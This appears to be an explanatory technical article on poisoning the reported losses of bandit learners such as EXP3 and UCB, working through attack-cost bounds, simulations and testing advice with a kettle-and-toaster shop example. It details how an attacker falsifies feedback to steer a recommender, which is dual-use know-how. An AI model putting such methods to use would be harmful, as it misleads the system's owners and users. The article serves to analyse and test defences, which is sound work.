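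expected attack cost ≤ MT^(1−ε) + T^(α+ε)/(α+ε),

apart from the same small extra term in Ma and Zhou's version.

The attack requires reports such as 0.968, which would look odd in a shop whose records contain only 0, 0.5 and 1. Ma, Wu and Zhu solve this problem for games by choosing at random between the lowest and highest permitted values, with probabilities that give the intended average. Around the millionth visit, the kettle manufacturer could likewise record a purchase for about 3 per cent of the visitors who ignore a kettle. The expected cost stays the same, because changing a loss from 1 to 0 with a probability of 0.032 changes it by 0.032 on average.

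### How fast the gap should shrink

A larger ε keeps the gap wider, so the learner chooses other arms less often, but the attacker must change the loss by more each time the learner chooses the target. The table shows both parts of the limit for tuned EXP3 with two products and a million visitors in the worst case, where the kettle's true loss is always 1.

| ε | Cost of rounds with a toaster | Cost of rounds with a kettle | Total |
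|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 418,300 | 6,600 | 424,900 |
| 0.25 | 52,700 | 42,200 | 94,800 |
| 0.4 | 6,600 | 279,100 | 285,700 |

As T grows, the part with the larger exponent determines the total. The exponents are 1 − ε and α + ε, and the larger one is minimized when they are equal, at ε = (1 − α)/2, which makes both (1 + α)/2. By Ma and Zhou's Corollary 4.8, the attack cost and the number of rounds with another arm are then both at most of order T^((1+α)/2). For EXP3, this is T^(3/4), with ε = 0.25. The constants also matter for a particular T, but at a million visitors they move the best ε only to about 0.26.

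At this rate, the cost per visitor falls slowly as the number of visitors grows. The limit is 53 per cent of the total for a thousand visitors, 9.5 per cent (94,800) for a million and 3 per cent for a hundred million. In the easier case with ρ = 0.5, it is 0.33 per cent for a million and 0.033 per cent for a hundred million.

An attacker who knows T can use a simpler method with a fixed gap g, which also makes the exponent easier to understand. Ma and Zhou don't discuss this method, but its limit follows from the same argument. The learner chooses another arm at most MT^α/g times, and lowering the target's loss costs at most gT. These two amounts are equal when g = √(MT^(α−1)), which makes each √M × T^((1+α)/2). With a million visitors, g is about 0.041 and the total limit is about 81,600. The shrinking gap costs somewhat more, but the attacker doesn't need to know T to use it.

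Zhang and colleagues found the same balance in a different setting, where a mediator watches no-regret learners play a game and pays them to move towards a chosen equilibrium. The payments can't be negative. They include a small reward for playing the equilibrium, which the mediator has to pay in almost every round, just as the kettle manufacturer has to keep lowering the kettle's loss. When learners with regret of order √T repeatedly play an ordinary one-shot game, the average payment and the average distance from the equilibrium both fall at the rate T^(−1/4), so the total payment over T rounds is of order T^(3/4).

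### A target that is sometimes near the maximum

Real products often fall between the two cases. Suppose the kettle's loss is 0.5 for almost all visitors, but one afternoon its picture fails to load and 2,000 visitors in a row ignore it. The first theorem's condition no longer holds, yet a limit of 94,800 seems far too high for an attack that needs to adjust so few kettle losses.

Ma and Zhou's Theorem 4.9 gives a closer limit for the general attack. For any ρ between 0 and 1, let τ (tau) be the number of rounds in which the target's true loss is above 1 − ρ. The expected number of rounds with another arm and the expected attack cost are then both at most

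ρ^(−1/(1−α−ε)) + τ + MT^α/ρ.

The three terms correspond to three groups of rounds. In the earliest rounds, the rule's gap is wider than ρ, so the attacker may lower the target's loss even when it is already below 1 − ρ. The first term is the number of these rounds, which is ρ^(−4) for EXP3 with ε = 1/4. The second group consists of the τ rounds in which the true loss is near the maximum. For both groups, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the learner chooses another arm every round and each round adds 1 to the attack cost. In the remaining rounds, the attacker leaves the target's loss unchanged, and each choice of another arm adds at least ρ to the observed regret. No other round can reduce this regret, because the target always has the lower reported loss. By the argument from the first theorem, the learner therefore chooses another arm at most MT^α/ρ times in the remaining rounds.

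For the kettle whose picture failed to load, ρ = 0.5 and τ = 2,000, so the limit is 16 + 2,000 + 3,330, or about 5,350. The attack uses neither ρ nor τ, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know when the picture will fail or for how long. Anyone estimating the attack's cost can choose the value of ρ that gives the lowest limit.

This theorem is less helpful if every visitor either buys a product or ignores it. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors would buy the kettle if they saw it. Its loss is then 1 for about 950,000 of a million visitors, which makes τ too large for the formula to be useful and leaves only the limit of 94,800.

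A small extension of Ma and Zhou's proof gives a lower figure if the visitors are independent of one another. EXP3 chooses a product before the visitor responds, so it can't show toasters only to visitors who would have ignored the kettle. Each toaster shown therefore adds 0.05 to the observed regret on average, and the regret bound allows at most 1,665/0.05, or about 33,300 toasters. The manufacturer can use the simpler attack, which leaves the kettle's losses unchanged. In general, ρ can be 1 minus the target's average loss, as long as this average stays the same whatever happened in earlier rounds. The general attack's limit is lower only if fewer than about 1.8 per cent of visitors would buy the kettle.

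### If the attacker misjudges the regret rate

The simpler attack, which leaves the target's loss unchanged, doesn't use the regret rate, which matters only for predicting the attack's cost. The general attack uses the rate α to set the gap, but Ma and Zhou note that an upper bound on α is enough.

Overestimating the rate makes the gap wider than necessary and raises the attack cost. If the kettle manufacturer assumes a rate of 3/4 for tuned EXP3 when the actual rate is 1/2, the corollary's formula gives ε = 1/8 and a gap of t^(−1/8). By the earlier calculation, the shop then shows at most about 9,400 toasters, but the limit on the attack cost rises from 94,800 to about 212,600. The cost is still sublinear, of order T^(7/8).

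If the manufacturer underestimates the rate, the attack might still work, but the theorem may no longer guarantee it. Suppose the manufacturer assumes 1/2 and the learner's regret may be as large as order T^0.8. The gaps add up to only order T^(3/4), so for large T the learner could show a toaster to every visitor and still stay within its regret bound.

The attacker also can't work out the constant M from the rate. The shop's owner can better estimate the cost, because they know which algorithm the shop runs, how many arms it has and how it sets its learning rate.

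### If the attacker reaches only some rounds

Ma and Zhou's attacker can change the loss in every round. Fake visitors or infected computers usually account for only part of a shop's traffic, so an attacker using them can change the loss in only some rounds. The theorems don't cover this case. The following estimates extend the same reasoning to it, using the kettle (true loss 0.5) and the toaster (true loss 0).

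Suppose the manufacturer can tamper with a share q of visits, spread at random over the million visitors. If it reports a loss of 1 for the toaster on these visits and can't change the others, the toaster's average reported loss is q. The kettle looks better only if q is above 0.5. In that case, each time the shop shows the toaster, the observed regret grows by q − 0.5 on average.

| Share of visits the manufacturer reaches | Limit on toasters shown | Limit on attack cost |
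|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,330 | 3,330 |
| 90% | 4,160 | 3,750 |
| 75% | 6,660 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 16,650 | 9,990 |
| 50% | none | none |

When q is between one third and one half, the manufacturer can still steer the shop by also lowering the kettle's reported loss, but the cost grows linearly with the number of visitors. With q = 0.4, the kettle's average reported loss has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.4, which costs about 0.1 per visitor, or 100,000 for a million visitors. When q is below one third, the toaster's average reported loss stays lower than the kettle's even if the manufacturer reports 1 for every toaster and 0 for every kettle it can reach. EXP3's guarantee therefore implies that the share of visitors who see a kettle tends to zero.

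These thresholds depend on how much better the toaster really is. If its true loss were 0.4 instead of 0, the manufacturer would need to reach only one sixth of the visits, because raising the toaster's loss to 1 on those visits would bring its average to the kettle's 0.5. Limited access therefore protects a shop less as the target's true loss gets closer to its rival's.

An attacker may also start late but reach every visit from then on. Suppose the manufacturer begins after the shop has had S visitors without tampering. Compared with always showing kettles, each toaster the shop showed before the attack reduced the observed regret by 0.5, and each one it shows afterwards adds 0.5. Under the regret bound, the shop can therefore show at most 3,330 more toasters after the attack starts than before. It showed at most S toasters before the attack, so the attack cost is at most S + 3,330. If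 S is 100,000, the limit is about 103,300, instead of 3,330 for an attack that starts with the first visitor. The attack cost stays sublinear in T only if S is also sublinear in T.

### If the losses depend on earlier choices

Ma and Zhou assume that the environment fixed all its losses before the first round. The template is then also a fixed list, so a guarantee for fixed lists applies to it. The manufacturer copies the kettle's template losses from the true ones, so if visitors respond to what the shop has shown before, the template losses depend on the learner's earlier choices.

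The argument still holds for EXP3 in this case. It compares the learner with a single arm, the target, and needs only a bound on the difference between their expected total losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the largest such difference over all arms the pseudo-regret, and their bound of √(2TK ln K) on it holds even when losses aren't fixed in advance. So the limit of 3,330 toasters also applies in a shop whose customers react, as long as the kettle's loss stays at or below 0.5. For other learners, this depends on whether their guarantees cover adaptive environments.

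Ma, Wu and Zhu prove a result of this kind for games, where each player's losses depend on what the other players do, and the others respond to that player's earlier moves. The outsider changes the payoffs so that each player's target move is better than any alternative, whatever the others do. The number of rounds in which the players miss the joint target is of order T^α times the number of players, because they miss it whenever even one player chooses something else.

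The attack cost can still rise if customers react to the steering. Once the shop shows a kettle to nearly everyone, regular visitors may tire of kettles and begin to ignore them. The kettle's loss could then rise from 0.5 towards 1, and the manufacturer would need the general attack, with its limit of 94,800.

### If the arms share structure

The template can raise the losses of all other arms without affecting the target only because EXP3 learns about each arm separately. Some learners assume that the arms are related. Suppose the shop adds a gift set containing a kettle and a toaster, and uses a learner that assumes the set's average loss is halfway between those of the two products. A manufacturer who wants to promote the gift set can't use a template that fits this assumption and gives the set a lower average loss than both products, since the average of two numbers is never lower than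 both. If the manufacturer reports losses that don't fit the assumption, the learner's regret guarantee no longer applies.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for such cases in linear Markov decision processes. In these, each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next, and both the rewards and these effects are linear functions of known features. The test searches for altered rewards that fit the linear model, leave the target behaviour's rewards unchanged and make that behaviour better than every alternative by the largest possible gap. If this gap is positive, the argument in this section applies, so the learner departs from the target in only a sublinear number of rounds, and the attacker alters rewards only in those rounds. If the gap isn't positive, the attack cost has to grow linearly, even against a standard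 learner with no defences.

EXP3 has no such protection. Its guarantee covers every table of losses between 0 and 1, including tables in which the gift set has a lower loss than either product in it. The manufacturer could therefore steer an EXP3 learner to the set at the cost given in Theorem 4.3.

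## Comparing the estimates with simulations

Ma and Zhou tested both of their attacks on a simulated EXP3 learner with two arms. They ran the simulations for between a thousand and a million rounds and averaged each result over ten trials. All the true losses were constant. In one experiment, the target arm had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm had a loss of 0. In the second experiment, the target's loss was 1.

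### What the simulations found

For the clicked kettle, the attacker did not change the kettle's losses and reported a loss of 1 for every toaster. Ma and Zhou found that the kettle's share of rounds rose from 81.5 per cent at a thousand rounds to 98.5 per cent at a million, while the attack cost rose from 185 to 14,500. Without an attacker, the kettle's share at a million rounds was 1.5 per cent.

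Each toaster shown adds exactly 1 to this attacker's attack cost, so the attack cost equals the number of toasters shown. With 14,500 toasters, the observed regret is about 7,250 and the true regret is about 492,750. These differ slightly from the earlier figures because those used the rounded share.

Promoting the ignored kettle requires the general attack, which also lowers the kettle's own reported loss. With ε = 0.25 and a million rounds, the learner showed the kettle in 92.4 per cent of rounds, and the attack changed the reported losses by a total of 114,000. About 76,000 of this came from raising the toaster's loss and 38,000 from lowering the kettle's. The reductions would have totalled about 42,200 if the learner had shown a kettle in every round. The 4,200 difference is the observed regret, which is the sum of the gaps between the two reported losses in the rounds with a toaster.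 The true regret is about 924,000, because each round with a kettle incurs a loss of 1 and a toaster would have incurred none.

The steering worked, and for the clicked kettle the cost per visitor fell from 0.185 to 0.0145. But the figures for a million rounds exceed the theorems' upper bounds for tuned EXP3.

| Simulation | Toasters shown | Limit for tuned EXP3 | Attack cost | Limit for tuned EXP3 |
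|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked kettle, 1,000 rounds | 185 | 105 | 185 | 105 |
| Clicked kettle, 1,000,000 rounds | 14,500 | 3,330 | 14,500 | 3,330 |
| Ignored kettle, 1,000,000 rounds | 76,000 | 52,700 | 114,000 | 94,800 |

The costs also grew faster than the bounds. For the clicked kettle, the cost increased 78-fold while the number of rounds increased a thousandfold, giving an exponent of log 78/log 1,000, or 0.63, compared with 0.5 in the bound. For the ignored kettle, the exponent was about 0.81, compared with 0.75 in the bound. A cost can grow faster than its bound for a while if it starts far below it, but this doesn't explain the result for the clicked kettle, whose cost was already above its bound at a thousand rounds.

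### Why the simulated learner exceeds its bound

The discrepancy also appears in the run without an attacker, so the attack isn't the cause. In that run, the learner showed about 15,000 kettles to visitors who would have bought a toaster, each adding 0.5 to its regret. The total of about 7,500 is more than four times the theorem's upper bound of 1,665 for tuned EXP3. The simulated learner must therefore differ from tuned EXP3 in its learning rate or in some other way. Ma and Zhou give neither the learning rate nor the code, so the cause has to be inferred from the results.

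Tuned EXP3 should do much better than its limit in this experiment. On average, the toaster's estimated loss exceeds the kettle's by 0.5 per round. After t rounds the kettle's weight is larger by a factor of about exp(0.5ηt), so the toaster's probability is about 1/(1 + exp(0.5ηt)). Adding up these probabilities gives (ln 2)/(0.5η), or roughly 1,700 toasters in a million rounds. This calculation ignores random fluctuations in the estimates, but these should add few toasters here.

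A learning rate set too low would raise the count, but to match the reported figures it would have to be about a quarter of the tuned value at a thousand rounds and about a ninth at a million. No usual method of setting the rate produces these values.

A different update rule fits better. Under this rule, the learner uses the tuned η, and each time it shows a toaster, the logarithm of the toaster's weight falls by η times the difference between the two reported losses. Showing a kettle leaves the weights unchanged. Unlike EXP3, this rule doesn't divide by the arm's probability, so each showing of a toaster has the same effect whether one visitor in a hundred sees a toaster or one in two. The learner therefore takes much longer to shift away from toasters.

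For a constant gap g between the losses, a short calculation gives the number of toasters under this rule. Let y be the final difference between the logarithms of the two weights. It satisfies

e^y + y − 1 = ηgT,

and the number of toasters is y/(ηg). With a million rounds and g = 0.5, y is 6.02 and the learner shows about 14,460 toasters. The same reasoning with a shrinking gap covers the ignored kettle.

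| Figure | Reported | Calculated without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Toasters, clicked kettle, 1,000 rounds | 185 | 187 |
| Toasters, clicked kettle, 1,000,000 rounds | 14,500 | 14,460 |
| Toasters, ignored kettle, 1,000,000 rounds | 76,000 | 76,300 |
| Attack cost, ignored kettle, 1,000,000 rounds | 114,000 | 114,300 |

The rule also explains the exponent of 0.63. Since y grows roughly in proportion to ln T, the number of toasters grows like √T × ln T, which looks like T^0.63 over this range.

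Even so, the fit doesn't prove that the simulation contained this error. A real bandit learner couldn't apply the rule as stated, because it never sees both losses in the same round, so the code may have produced similar numbers some other way. The theorems don't depend on the simulations, so the excess is no evidence against them. But someone who used the published figure of 14,500 for a properly tuned EXP3 would probably overstate the cost of steering it about eightfold.

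### The effect of changing ε

A larger ε means fewer toasters but a higher cost for each kettle. The figures below show how large the effect would be for the ignored kettle at a million rounds with other values of ε. They are calculated using the update rule that fits the reported figures, not taken from simulations.

| ε | Kettle's share | Cost of raising toaster losses | Cost of lowering kettle losses | Total |
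|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 248,000 | 5,000 | 253,000 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 76,000 | 38,000 | 114,000 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 19,000 | 273,000 | 292,000 |

As the theory predicts, ε = 0.25 has the lowest attack cost of the three. An attacker who cares more about the kettle's share than about the cost might still choose 0.4, which cuts the number of toasters to a quarter but multiplies the cost by about two and a half.

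### How to run such a test

This kind of test takes little code, and shop owners can run it on their own learners. In each round, the program should store every arm's probability and true loss, along with the chosen arm and its reported loss. The simulation has access to all the true losses, even though the learner and the attacker don't. The tester can use these records to calculate the target's share, the attack cost and both kinds of regret.

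The learner needs to be checked before an attack is simulated. One check fixes the probabilities of choosing the two arms at 0.9 and 0.1, gives both arms a loss of 1, and averages each arm's estimated loss over many draws. Both averages should be close to 1. If the code doesn't divide by the probability, they will be close to 0.9 and 0.1 instead. A second check runs the learner without an attacker and compares its average regret with the bound for the learning rate in use. An average clearly above the bound means the code or the assumed learning rate is wrong. Ma and Zhou's run without an attacker fails this check if they used the tuned learning rate.

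The tester must also know whether the system's EXP3 includes the extra uniform exploration of the 2002 version. With two arms, choosing uniformly in 1 per cent of rounds produces about 5,000 toasters in a million rounds, however successful the attack is. A tester who expected 1,700 toasters, the estimate without this exploration, would wrongly conclude that the attack had partly failed.

For the attacker's code, exact comparisons are possible:

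- The learner should choose the same arms in the tampered shop as in an honest shop whose true losses are the template losses, if both runs use the same random numbers. A single difference means that the attacker's code uses something it shouldn't, or that the learner sees a true loss somewhere.
- For the clicked kettle, the attack cost should equal the number of toasters exactly.
- For the ignored kettle, the cost of lowering the kettle's losses plus the observed regret should equal the sum of all the gaps, about 42,200 for a million rounds with ε = 0.25.

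To measure growth, the tester should run at least four values of T, each ten times the last, and retune η for each one. If η stays the same for every T, the second term of the regret bound grows linearly, and the bound no longer guarantees that the cost per visitor tends to zero. Plotting the logarithm of the cost against the logarithm of T gives a line whose slope estimates the exponent. The tester should also compare each point with its limit, because a learner with an error can still have sublinear costs, as the clicked-kettle experiment probably illustrates.

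The simulations should also vary the learning rate η separately, with T fixed. At a quarter of the tuned rate and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 3,540, which limits the clicked-kettle attack to about 7,080 toasters. The calculation above predicts about 6,660. At four times the tuned rate, the limit is again 7,080, but the count will probably be much lower because the learner should abandon toasters sooner. If the count doesn't change with η at all, that suggests the program isn't using the setting. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) includes a similar sweep without an attacker, varying EXP3's learning rate from 0.1 to 5.

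That work also offers a harder test than constant losses. Its reward sequences are grey values taken from 16 horizontal lines across a Jackson Pollock painting, with 2,000 values per line, and the best arm in hindsight changes over time. Steering a learner on such data would test the general attack when the target arm is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Most real products are closer to this than to a product that every visitor ignores.

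Ten trials are few for EXP3, whose bound on average regret doesn't extend to single runs, as Neu notes in *Explore no more*. An average over ten trials can easily miss a rare run in which the learner shows toasters for a long time. The tester should therefore run at least a hundred trials and report the average, the spread and the worst run. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is a good model for reporting, although it attacks learners that assume fixed reward distributions. It states the number of arms, the reward distributions, the noise, the number of rounds and the learners' settings, and gives the mean and variance over 20 repetitions. With the same information about Ma and Zhou's runs, a reader could quickly settle the question of the learning rate.

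### Evidence from other work

No one seems to have independently repeated the two experiments. Most research on attacks against bandits assumes that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed, according to the survey of related work in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which cites Ma and Zhou for the adversarial setting. Experiments are also scarce for learners designed to resist tampering. According to *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the literature usually discusses theoretical algorithms without practical implementations or empirical results.

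Two papers add theoretical support. Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker with a sublinear budget can push EXP3's regret close to linear. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies learners that see some information about each round before choosing and that take advice from several experts. It shows how altered rewards can make the expert who favours the target look best. An ordinary bandit is a special case, with the same information in every round and one expert for each arm, so the same type of attack could fool EXP3. This argument is about what must happen in the long run, and it includes no measurement of how much an attacker would have to alter the rewards over any particular number of rounds.

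Tests on real data exist for other learners. *Learning to Attack* (2026) compares attacks over 5,000 rounds on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Disin. Its five victims are neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network to predict rewards from information about each round. The attacker alters that information instead of the loss. The results show that attacks on bandits can work outside toy problems with constant losses, but they can't replace a test of EXP3 with altered losses. A dataset of past ratings would suit such a test only if it contained the loss of every product for every visitor, or allowed the tester to estimate it. Otherwise the tester could calculate the attack cost but not the true regret.

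Evidence from deployed systems is weaker still. Yang and colleagues cite click fraud and fake reviews, which do occur, as reasons to study corrupted feedback, but not as cases in which someone steered an EXP3 learner. Their most detailed example is a network that learns which route has the shortest delay. An attacker could detect the chosen route and flood it with dummy packets, which would really increase the delay. This example matches the model well because the attacker responds to each choice and uses resources to cause each extra delay, but it is hypothetical. To document a real attack, an investigator would need the learner's log of choices and reported losses, and an independent record of the true losses.

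## The least that steering can cost

The bounds on attack cost derived so far are upper bounds, and a cleverer attacker might need much less. Anyone relying on the learner also needs to know the smallest amount that could work. For EXP3, Ma and Zhou derive a lower bound from how slowly the algorithm reduces its probability of choosing an arm.

### How much loss it takes to drive out an arm

Suppose EXP3 draws the toaster, which had probability p, and receives a loss of ℓ. It then multiplies the toaster's weight by exp(−ηℓ/p). The total weight of all arms can't rise, so the toaster's new probability is at least p × exp(−ηℓ/p). Since exp(−x) is never below 1 − x, this is at least

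p × (1 − ηℓ/p) = p − ηℓ.

The division by p cancels out because a given loss cuts the weight of a rarely shown product by a larger factor, but that product has less probability to lose. So a reported loss of 1 never lowers a product's probability by more than η. If EXP3 draws the kettle instead, the toaster's probability stays the same or rises.

With two products, the toaster starts at one half. At any later point its probability is at least

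1/2 − η × (total loss reported for the toaster so far).

This is true in every run, however the attacker chooses what to report. In the two-round example from the beginning, η was 0.1 and the kettle's first loss was 1, so its probability could not have fallen below 0.4, and it fell only to 0.450.

Adding up the probabilities over all T rounds and averaging over the learner's draws gives Ma and Zhou's Lemma 5.1. For any arm a with starting probability p₁,

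expected rounds with arm a ≥ Tp₁ − ηT × (expected total loss the learner receives from arm a).

Ma and Zhou take the average at an earlier step but reach the same inequality. They note that if an arm has a loss of 0 in every round, EXP3 chooses it at least T/K times on average. An attacker therefore can't steer the shop merely by making kettles look good. If every visitor would buy the toaster, a manufacturer who hands out kettle coupons but doesn't alter the toaster's record can win at most half the visitors on average, even if everyone who sees a kettle buys it.

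### From the lemma to the attack cost

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to the clicked kettle (loss 0.5) and a toaster that every visitor would buy (loss 0). Let N be the expected number of toasters shown, L the expected total loss reported for toasters, and C the expected attack cost.

1. By the lemma, N ≥ T/2 − ηTL.
2. Rearranging gives L ≥ (1/2 − N/T)/η.
3. The toaster's true loss is always 0, so all the loss the learner sees for it comes from the attacker. Hence C ≥ L.
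4. Together, C ≥ (1/2 − N/T)/η.

If the steering succeeds, N/T tends to zero and the right-hand side approaches 1/(2η). Now let the shop set η = βT^(−α), where β is a positive constant and α is at least 1/2. The attack cost is then at least (1/2 − N/T) × T^α/β, which is of order T^α. EXP3's regret bound with this learning rate and two arms is

(ln 2/β) × T^α + β × T^(1−α).

The second term grows no faster than the first, so this learner does have regret rate α, as the theorem requires.

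In the published proof, Ma and Zhou write steps 1 and 2 as equalities and conclude that L tends to 1/(2η), but the lemma justifies only "at least" in each case. The theorem still holds because it claims only a lower bound, but 1/(2η) is not a prediction of the cost.

For tuned EXP3 with a million visitors, 1/(2η) is about 600. The cost of Ma and Zhou's attack on the clicked kettle has an upper limit of 3,330, and the calculation used to check their simulations gives a likely cost of about 1,700. Two effects that the lemma ignores account for most of the gap between 600 and 1,700. Showing the kettle adds to its own losses, which pushes the toaster's probability back up. This doubles the cost. As the toaster's weight falls, the total weight also falls, so the toaster's probability drops by less than ηℓ. This adds about another 39 per cent.

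An attacker could lower the cost slightly by also reporting a loss of 0 for kettles while more than about a third of visitors still see toasters. This adds some cost of its own, but it speeds up the shift enough to reduce the total. The same calculation, which ignores random fluctuations, then gives a total of about 1,560.

The minimum cost is lower if the attacker accepts partial success. Leaving the toaster with 10 per cent of the visitors costs at least 480, and leaving it with 25 per cent costs at least 300. The minimum rises with the number of products. If there are K arms and all except the target have a true loss of 0, the lemma applies to each non-target arm, and successful steering costs at least (1 − 1/K)/η in total. For ten arms and a million visitors this is about 1,330, compared with an upper limit of 13,570.

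### Which attackers and learners the theorem covers

Theorem 5.2 concerns an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the shop runs and so must succeed against every learner with regret rate α. To prove that the attack cost must sometimes be of order T^α, Ma and Zhou need only one learner that requires this cost, and they use EXP3 with η of order T^(−α).

A shop owner can't infer a minimum attack cost from a regret bound alone, because learners that satisfy the same bound can have different attack costs. Tuned EXP3 has regret of order T^0.5, so it also satisfies a bound of order T^0.8, yet the attack cost of steering it to the clicked kettle is at most of order T^0.5.

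For the particular learner in the proof, however, the inequality in step 4 holds even if the attacker has read the shop's code and knows η exactly. The limit of 600 therefore applies to any manipulation of the losses in this shop, as long as the learner is EXP3 with that value of η.

The true losses matter more. If the toaster had a loss of 0.4 instead of 0, the attacker would have less to do, and step 3 would fail. If it had a loss of 1, EXP3 would abandon it without any attack. The theorem establishes that some shops have a high attack cost, and the worked shop is one of them because its toaster has a loss of 0.

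When the target's loss stays below the maximum by a fixed margin, the lower and upper bounds on attack cost have the same power of T, T^α. Ma and Zhou therefore call their attack asymptotically optimal in this case, meaning that no attack that works against all such learners can have a cost with a smaller exponent. This optimality doesn't cover constant factors, as the figures of 600 and 3,330 illustrate.

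### Slower learning raises both the attack cost and the regret

The minimum attack cost is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so a shop can raise it by making its algorithm learn more slowly. The table shows the effect for two products and a million visitors. The last column gives the upper limit for the clicked kettle, which is twice the regret bound.

| Learning rate η | Regret bound | Least attack cost | Upper limit on attack cost |
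|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00083 (tuned) | 1,665 | 600 | 3,330 |
| T^(−0.5) = 0.001 | 1,690 | 500 | 3,390 |
| T^(−0.6) = 0.00025 | 3,010 | 1,990 | 6,020 |
| T^(−0.7) = 0.000063 | 11,050 | 7,920 | 22,100 |
| T^(−0.8) = 0.000016 | 43,750 | 31,500 | 87,500 |

Going from T^(−0.5) to T^(−0.8) multiplies the least attack cost by 63 and the regret bound by 26. The learner's actual regret can also be large, even with no attacker. The slowest learner in the table would show about 87,400 kettles before settling on the toaster, and each would add 0.5 to its regret, for a total of about 43,700.

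Both effects occur because a learner that needs a lot of false evidence to abandon the toaster needs just as much true evidence to abandon the kettle. At η = 0 nobody could steer the shop, but it would show the two products equally often forever.

Slower learning also doesn't prevent the attack. For any fixed α below 1, the required change to the reported losses per visitor still tends to zero. With a learning rate of T^(−0.8) and a million visitors, the manufacturer would have to change the losses by between 0.03 and 0.09 per visitor. That may be too expensive for someone who pays for each fake click, but it would make little difference to someone with write access to the database.

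### Why UCB is cheaper to steer

Learners that assume fixed reward distributions are much easier to steer. The logarithmic attack cost in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* applies to UCB and to ε-greedy, a learner that usually picks the arm with the best average so far but sometimes picks one at random. An attacker who knows T in advance can steer UCB at an attack cost of order √(log T).

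UCB ranks each arm by its average reward plus a bonus of 3σ√(log t/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus is largest after one try, at 3σ√(log t). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this and needs only one large change per rival arm. When UCB first tries a rival, the attacker lowers that reward so far below the target arm's average that the bonus cannot make up the difference within T rounds. With high probability, UCB never tries the rival again.

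If the attacker doesn't know T, it can widen the gap exponentially each time UCB returns to the rival. UCB then returns only on the order of log log T times, and the total cost remains of order √(log T), up to log log factors. In a simulation in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, even the earlier, less efficient attack made UCB choose the target in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

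An attacker can't do the same to ε-greedy, because it tries arms at random whatever rewards the attacker reports. When the chance of a random choice shrinks like 1/t, the learner tries the rival about log T times. Each time, the attacker has to offset another good reward to keep the rival's average below the target's.

A later version of *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves lower bounds on how much an attacker must change the rewards in total when the number of rounds T is sufficiently large. The bounds are for two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, where the better arm's average is higher by Δ. If the attacker changes UCB's rewards by less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 in total, then with probability 0.9 the attack fails, meaning that UCB chooses the better arm more than T/26 times.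 For ε-greedy, the corresponding threshold is cΔ(log T)/6, where the constant c sets how often the algorithm explores. These bounds establish how the required change grows with T, but they are of little use for a particular shop, because with Δ and σ both 0.5, the UCB threshold is still below zero at a million rounds.

Zuo's earlier version suggests that UCB is perhaps the easiest learner to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as ε-greedy. But randomness alone can't explain the difference. Thompson sampling is also randomised, since it draws a plausible average for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest draw, yet the later version shows that steering it costs only order √(log T) too.

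Steering EXP3 takes more falsification than steering UCB because EXP3 draws arms at random and changes their probabilities in small steps. UCB relies on averages, so an extreme first result can rule out an arm, and its deterministic rule then keeps it from trying that arm again. EXP3 has to allow for losses that change over time, and no single report can move a probability by more than η. Until the reported losses add up to hundreds, EXP3 keeps drawing the toaster with substantial probability, and the attacker has to falsify the result each time.

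| Learner | Feedback and permitted changes | Order of least cost | Order of best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, Thompson sampling | fixed distributions, changes of any size | √(log T) | √(log T), apart from log log factors |
| ε-greedy | fixed distributions, changes of any size | log T | log T |
| Tuned EXP3, target below the maximum loss | any losses from 0 to 1, reports in the same range | √T | √T |
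| Tuned EXP3, target at the maximum loss | any losses from 0 to 1, reports in the same range | √T | T^(3/4) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because in the first two the attacker can report rewards of any size. In the shop, with σ = 0.5 and a million visitors, the one-off change to the reward for UCB's first toaster would have to exceed 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* acknowledges that bounded rewards need a new analysis. The clicked kettle gives a fairer comparison, because both learners receive reported rewards between 0 and 1. Steering UCB there costs at most 340 by the earlier estimate, and steering tuned EXP3 costs at least 600.

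### When the target already has the maximum loss

For the kettle that every visitor ignores, the lower and upper bounds are far apart. The proof of Theorem 5.2 never uses the kettle's loss, so the lower bound of order T^α still applies, but it omits the loss changes the attacker must make for a bad target to look better. The upper bound is of order T^((1+α)/2). For tuned EXP3 and a million visitors, the lower bound is 600 and the upper bound is 94,800. The exponents get closer as α approaches 1. Ma and Zhou leave the gap as an open problem, and no later work appears to have closed it.

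The nearest result concerns UCB. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a log of past results, to which the attacker can add fake records before the learner goes live. Every fake reward has to lie in the permitted range, and the attacker tries to add as few records as possible. If the target's average reward is clearly above the minimum, order K log T records are enough. If it is close to the minimum, the attacker needs order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) records, and the paper proves that this is the lowest order possible for any attack that makes UCB choose the target in every live round.

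The attacker needs more fake records when the target is bad because genuine results gradually dilute the favorable fake ones. The attacker can add more favorable records for the target, or more unfavorable records for its rivals so that a smaller advantage is enough. The mix that needs the fewest records puts about two thirds of them on the target. For two products, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the formula gives roughly 59,000 fake records. A very bad target therefore greatly increases the number needed, even for a learner that otherwise takes very few fake records to steer.

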